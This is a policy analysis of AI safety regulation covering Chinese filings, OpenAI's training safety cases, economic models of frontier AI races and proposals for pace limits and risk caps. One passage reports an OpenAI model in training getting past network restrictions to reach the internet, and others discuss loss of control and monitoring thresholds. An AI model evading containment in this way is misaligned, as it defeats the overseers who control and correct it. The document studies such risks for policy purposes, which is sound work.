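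According to an opinion article in Observer, the Chinese assessment system emphasises content controls, social stability, national security and compliance with state requirements. The tests under discussion in the United States focus more on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A Chinese service could therefore pass its assessment without thorough testing for those dangers.

Filings have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 services filed in 2025, which brought the total to 748. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 by the end of February 2026, and the regulator listed another 72 for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI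 services*. Adding these gives 868 services, many of which are probably far from the frontier. Applications that merely connect to a filed model go through a simpler local registration.

Chinese models improved quickly in the same period. When the rules took effect, no model had overtaken GPT-4 on the Epoch index, so China's best was at least five months behind. By Mozilla's estimate, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the American leaders by just over four months in September 2026. The two figures come from different measures, so they don't prove the gap narrowed. But American models improved greatly in those three years, and Chinese developers could not have stayed this close without improving at a similar rate.

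The Chinese case doesn't show what effect the assessments had, because nobody knows how fast Chinese models would have improved without them. Over the same years, American export controls restricted Chinese developers' access to chips, while distillation from American models helped them catch up. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally before filing. At most, the case shows that a country can require assessments of public AI services and still have fast-improving models. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to know how long each filing delayed a release and whether the company's next model came later as a result.

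### Slower release or earlier checks?

Some people see an advantage in a release test that does not restrict research. The article in Observer argues that investment and research should continue at full speed, while companies take more care over when they release a model. It compares AI developers with drug companies, which keep developing new compounds but can't sell them until they have passed safety tests. On this view, society gets safer products without giving up the benefits of research or the American lead over China.

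The comparison works well for misuse by customers but less well for a model that can act outside the laboratory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face breach was more like a new aeroplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Drug regulation also starts before the product is ready for sale. American companies need the regulator's permission before they first try a new drug on people.

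The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build and require safety guarantees before development begins. One reason is that a company might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after creating it, when someone could already steal it. Another is that future models may keep learning while in use, so a test at release would soon be out of date. However, developers would have to guarantee the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet, and forecasts of its capabilities may be wrong.

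Checks during training are a compromise, since evaluators can examine an unfinished model before it becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, though it would be written before there was a finished system to deploy. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

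Under the guidelines, the safety case explains how the developer will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

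Sam Altman had explained the reasoning two weeks earlier, saying that older safety policies focused on the release of finished models and that the industry now needed to pay more attention to how it developed them. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also accepted that this would slow progress.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If no other work could continue, a halt of that length would leave a developer about 6 per cent lower on the measure that doubles every four months. Losing 11 days in every cycle would put the developer much further behind over time.

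OpenAI's reviewers all work for OpenAI, and its guidelines bind no other company. A rival that trains without safety cases can therefore gain research time, much as the hasty developer in the first example gained sales by skipping tests. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

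The essay proposes requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. A developer that couldn't do so would have to stop advancing, so the common floor would cover training as well as release. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

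The thresholds also need a measure that works for every company. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the improvement a model gains from reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

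## Would developers compete harder on capability once the safety minimum is fixed?

A testing floor would prevent developers from gaining time by skipping required tests. They might therefore put more into research, where they can still gain time, to make up for the time they lose to testing.

Simple arithmetic suggests that developers wouldn't compete harder. Suppose each week of head start is worth $45 million to a developer. It can gain six weeks by skipping tests, and it can buy more by spending on research, at $10 million for the first week, $20 million for the second, $30 million for the third and so on. The developer skips the tests and buys four weeks, because a fifth would cost $50 million. If a law then requires the tests, the developer loses the six weeks but still buys only four, because a fifth would still cost more than it is worth.

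A fixed safety minimum would make developers compete harder on capability only if it changed the benefits or drawbacks of moving a week faster. It would most likely do so by lowering the risk of a catastrophe. Developers have their own reasons to avoid one, which hold them back a little. If the minimum makes AI safer, they have less reason to hold back, much as people may drive faster in cars with better brakes.

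Nobody seems to have measured whether developers compete harder on capability once a safety minimum is fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence even on the long-term effectiveness of voluntary safety measures common to leading developers. The available evidence on competition comes from economic models.

### Three firms and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) follows three firms through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the main example, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress speeds up because computing power doubles every six months and better models help with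 the research, so the firms need about 15 months to get halfway and three for the rest.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. It comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks, and a year of it at the 5 per cent share cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A slower firm therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. In Gan's main example, the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the danger.

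A catastrophe at any of the three firms ruins them all. Otherwise, one firm wins a commercial prize worth three times the business that each firm keeps anyway. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds of winning against each rival by about 1.08, so a firm that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

### The price of a month's delay

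Let V be the amount by which the total danger would fall if all N firms arrived a month later. Each firm contributes equally to the danger, so if only one firm arrives a month later, the danger falls by V/N.

A month's delay hurts that firm in two ways. It receives its payoff a month later, which reduces the payoff's value by the monthly discount rate, r. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. When the firms are level, its chance of winning falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of firms and κ measures how much winning depends on arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so with three firms the chance falls by 1.67 percentage points.

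If each firm keeps business worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, a firm with a one-in-three chance of winning expects a payoff of 2. Lowering that chance by 1.67 percentage points reduces the expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5 per cent. In general, the proportional loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, here 0.5.

A firm accepts the delay only if the fall in danger is at least as large as the two costs:

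V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three firms and a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. In the main example, where the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a month's delay that reduces the danger by this much lowers the risk by about two percentage points. A firm acting alone would refuse to delay for a month if doing so lowered the risk by less than that.

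A common rule on pace would delay all three firms together, so none would become less likely to win the prize. Together they would also count the whole fall in danger, so they would accept any month of delay for which V was at least r, or 0.25 per cent. A firm in the race therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the three firms would together.

In Gan's calculation, the common rule that is best for the firms would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. The firms would put only 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research. They would accept so little partly because the model leaves out their earnings from customers, and because they lose only about 3 per cent a year by waiting.

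### Raising the safety minimum

The paper's closest equivalent to a testing floor is an increase in the share of computing power that every firm must spend on safety. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the lengths in the last two rows of the table.

| Required safety share | Research share the firms choose | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if pace is also coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
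| 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 17 months | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The firms do speed up, because more safety research leaves less danger ahead, and a month's delay therefore removes slightly less of it than before. At a research share of 50 per cent, a month's delay no longer meets the 8.3 per cent condition, so the firms do more research until the condition is met again or they run out of computing power. With a 25 per cent safety share, they run out, as research takes all of the remaining 75 per cent, leaving none for customers.

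But the minimum still makes everyone safer, cutting the risk by 21 percentage points. If the firms had kept research at 50 per cent, Gan's equations would put the risk at about 46 per cent. By speeding up, they lose about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk.

Raising the safety minimum alone achieves much less than also coordinating the pace of development. Gan expects the White House Accord to lower the risk without slowing the race, because it covers audits but not speed.

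A floor might also increase competition by bringing firms closer together, since gaining time on a rival matters most when the two are level. This effect is very small in Gan's contest. Closing a six-week gap between two firms makes the increase in a firm's chance of winning from another month only about 0.3 per cent larger.

### How far to trust the result

Gan took several of his main numbers, including the three firms, the 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk, from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. He also assumed that firms in a race use half of their computing power for research, and chose κ to produce that share. The 8.3 per cent follows from these assumptions, and nobody has observed it in a real company.

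A lower risk weakens the results. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a racing firm accepts a month's delay in return for a 1.7 per cent fall in danger. That is about seven times the figure under the common rule, rather than 33 times. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to about 4 per cent. Below a risk of roughly 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the firms spend half of their computing power on research. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but Gan argues that the figure for his model should be higher because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff is under way.

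The paper is also a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all its output.

Safety research also differs from testing because, in Gan's model, it produces lasting knowledge that protects every later AI system, whereas a test may only find faults in one. A test that delayed release without reducing the danger inside the laboratory would give Gan's firms no reason to speed up.

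In the model, firms take all the computing power for faster research from their customers and lose nothing by doing so. This is the most doubtful assumption when the model is applied to a testing floor, because real developers need customers' money to pay for their next AI system. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It assumes instead that each firm divides scarce resources only between speed and safety. A minimum that forced these firms to spend more on safety would slow them down by leaving less for speed.

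Real developers are somewhere in between. They can take computing power from customers, though they lose revenue, and they can raise more money while investors are willing. They would probably draw on all of these sources to meet a small safety minimum, and the pace would change very little. The effect of a 25 per cent minimum is much harder to predict.

### The number of competitors

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda, a coauthor, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Two of the three authors work at the Harris School.

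Gan gets a similar result in the main version of his model. With two firms, the firms put 11 per cent of their computing power into research and face a 53 per cent risk. With four, they put in 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent risk. This version assumes that adding a firm doesn't raise the industry's total danger if the pace stays the same. If each firm instead adds a fixed amount of danger, more competition can make firms do less research, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five firms.

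A testing floor could slow the race if it drove out a competitor near the front. But the fixed costs of testing fall most heavily on small developers, and few of them are near the front. If a competitor did leave, customers would lose some of the benefits of competition, such as lower prices.

Who pays for the tests may matter too. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes the race safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. If the government paid for testing, developers would have more of their own money to spend, which could improve safety in a small industry and reduce it in a crowded one.

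The two papers differ on what one careful firm can achieve. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that if one company could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main example, they slow down only a little. When one of three firms adopts the near-halt that the common rule requires, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, only 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. Gan also finds that if the prize were small compared with the firms' other business, rivals could speed up in response to a little restraint.

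### Restraint without a government

In Gan's model, each firm chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't punish a rival for racing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed whenever they like. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger unless a firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, in which case both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

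Under some conditions, two firms can keep to a safe pace without government intervention. Each holds back as long as the other does, and if one speeds up, both race from then on.

An invented example shows when the threat works. Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits at a rate of 40 per cent a year, while its rival's progress lowers them at 20 per cent a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, that the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and that racing carries the same yearly risk of disaster however far ahead of safety the firms are.

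If both firms race instead of keeping the safe pace, each firm's profits grow faster by half of 40 − 20, or 10 percentage points a year. The threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace when the danger is above 10 per cent a year, because both then prefer that pace to racing. If the danger is lower, both would rather race, so the threat does not deter them.

Between 10 and 20 per cent, however, a race can also sustain itself. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless would gain a little safety by slowing down but lose more by falling behind. The upper limit is half of 40 per cent, the rate at which the firm gives up growth in its own profits by slowing to the safe pace. Above 20 per cent, holding back for a time is the better choice even against a rival that never does.

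These results assume that each firm can see how capable the other's models are. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep a new model to themselves for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival notices. In the invented example, the longest delay that still allows restraint depends on the danger:

| Yearly danger from racing | Can the firms keep a safe pace? | Longest delay before deployment |
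|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | No | None |
| 11% | Yes | About 6 months |
| 15% | Yes | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Yes | Any length |

In this version of the model, both firms could still end up racing, whatever the level of danger. Meeting the conditions in the table therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Could shared testing support restraint?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators with inside access, such as METR, could help by revealing a firm's progress before deployment. Their model does not include a testing requirement, so what follows about testing is an inference from it.

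If the same evaluators regularly tested every developer's internal models and shared the results, a developer that broke away could not hide it for long. Testing only at release would help much less, because rivals would soon see the model anyway. It could even do harm if the results stay secret, because a 30-day review would delay both the release and rivals' knowledge of the model by 30 days. In the example with an 11 per cent danger, two firms that normally kept new models to themselves for five and a half months would then exceed the six-month limit, and restraint would break down. The regulator could avoid this by announcing a model's capabilities when the developer submits it.

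In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks. Those teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can respond, and they hold back because their rivals could respond too. Real developers can also respond, within months if not days. But knowing each other's capabilities helps only if they are already trying to hold back. If they are racing, it could do harm, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

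Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are more likely to race when racing is less dangerous. Suppose a testing floor cut the danger of racing from 11 to 9 per cent a year. That is below the 10 per cent limit, so two firms that had kept to the safe pace would now race, and the public would face more danger than before. If the floor also sped up progress on safety, say from half of the firms' top speed to 60 per cent, the limit would fall to 8 per cent. The danger would then be above the limit, and restraint would be possible again. A floor that helps developers learn how to make models safer is therefore more useful than one that only makes current models a little less dangerous. A floor could cause this harm only if firms were holding back before it was introduced, and there is little sign of that at the frontier in 2026 beyond some pauses of a few weeks.

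### A limit on pace

A common rule on pace would limit capability research directly. The AI Futures Project proposes several versions. The simplest is a temporary halt, during which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would require them to use at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capability.

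The next table puts these shares into Gan's model. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from its equations.

| Rule for all three firms | Research share | Safety share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| Safety minimum only | 75% | 25% | 16 months | 54% |
| Research limit only | 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| Both | 5% | 25% | 33 months | About 12% |

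A safety minimum and a limit on pace work much better together, because each additional month then also produces more safety knowledge. This is the best argument for adding the limit to the minimum. The argument depends on the same assumptions as the rest of Gan's results, and on safety research not improving capability. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety work to help capability, by about as much as spending another 5 per cent of computing power on research would.

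Another version would let developers use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress most if AI had begun to speed up its own development dramatically, and very little otherwise. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that such a speed-up will happen.

A limit on pace would also make customers wait longer for better models, including models that could help with medicine or science. Gan leaves out these losses, which would be large, so his calculation can't show whether the public as a whole would gain.

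### A cap on assessed risk

Slowing every developer down by the same amount also ignores differences in how careful they are. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred scheme, the government would set a maximum level of risk, and several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk each company's work creates. A company above the maximum would have to reduce its risk or stop.

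Suppose the cap is 1 per cent a month, and two developers with equally capable models create risks of 0.8 and 1.6 per cent. Both might pass the same release test. Under the cap, the second would have to slow down, or stop until it was safer. If risk is proportional to research speed, it would have to slow down by more than a third, while the first could go 25 per cent faster. Developers would then compete partly on safety, because a safer developer could move faster. A testing floor gives them no such reward for exceeding the minimum.

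The AI Futures Project gives an example in which three companies may each take a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month, for a total risk of about 40 per cent. At that limit, the three would reach the total in about 17 months. Six companies would reach 64 per cent in the same time, so the cap for each would have to fall as more companies joined. The group admits that even 1 per cent is enormous. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

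The main objection is that nobody can yet measure such a risk with any precision. Even capability is hard to measure, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If assessors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, they might place the safer developer in the example above the cap and stop it, while letting the riskier one continue.

A cap on estimated risk would also give officials more room to treat companies unequally. A limit on computing power applies the same number to everyone, and an auditor can check it. A risk estimate depends on judgement, so a government could use it against a company it disliked, and the assessors' bias would be hard to prove. Companies would also press assessors for lower estimates. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with simpler rules while the government and assessors prepare for the harder task of capping risk.

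### Enforcement and competition law

A limit on pace gives firms a strong incentive to cheat. If all three of Gan's firms followed the common rule, one that secretly finished a month early would gain about 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff and lose less than 0.1 per cent to the added danger. Its rivals would be moving slowly, so even a little secret research would help it get ahead.

Auditors inside the companies could check how they use their computing power. But a developer could have an outside company generate training data for it, or train on records of its customers' use, and count that computing as service to customers. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. It also expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since much work is a mixture, so it would make companies publish the results and most of the code from the required safety research.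 A company that used the computing power meant for safety research to improve capability would then be helping its rivals too.

Gan finds that complete openness could replace a limit on pace. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would withhold some results or publish them late, and foreign competitors would read whatever was published.

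Developers that agreed to slow their research or to test for longer could get into trouble under competition law. Gan points to US Justice Department guidance that judges certain joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks his model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless. A research limit or testing requirement imposed by the government would avoid most of this problem. The research limit could still protect the leaders, since a slower industry gives followers fewer chances to overtake them unless the rule lets followers catch up.

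### Whether to limit the pace now

Foreign competition constrains a national limit on pace more than it constrains a 30-day test. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. In Gan's main example, the best common rule that delays the takeoff by at most a year cuts the risk from 75 to 47 per cent. The 25 per cent safety minimum cuts it to 54 per cent without delay, so a country that can't slow down for more than a year might reduce the risk almost as much with a demanding safety minimum as with a limit on pace.

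In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should decide the pace, rather than any single laboratory or company.

Others want to prepare for a limit without imposing one yet. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but finds it less clear how much this will speed up capability or how dangerous it will be. It also warns that a public backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify that both sides keep to any future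 limits.

Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow development aggressively now. They all favour doing so once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. In the meantime, they want to try requiring developers to spend 5 to 20 per cent of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. If auditors also recorded what companies cut to meet the requirement, the trial would show whether the computing power came from serving customers or from capability research.
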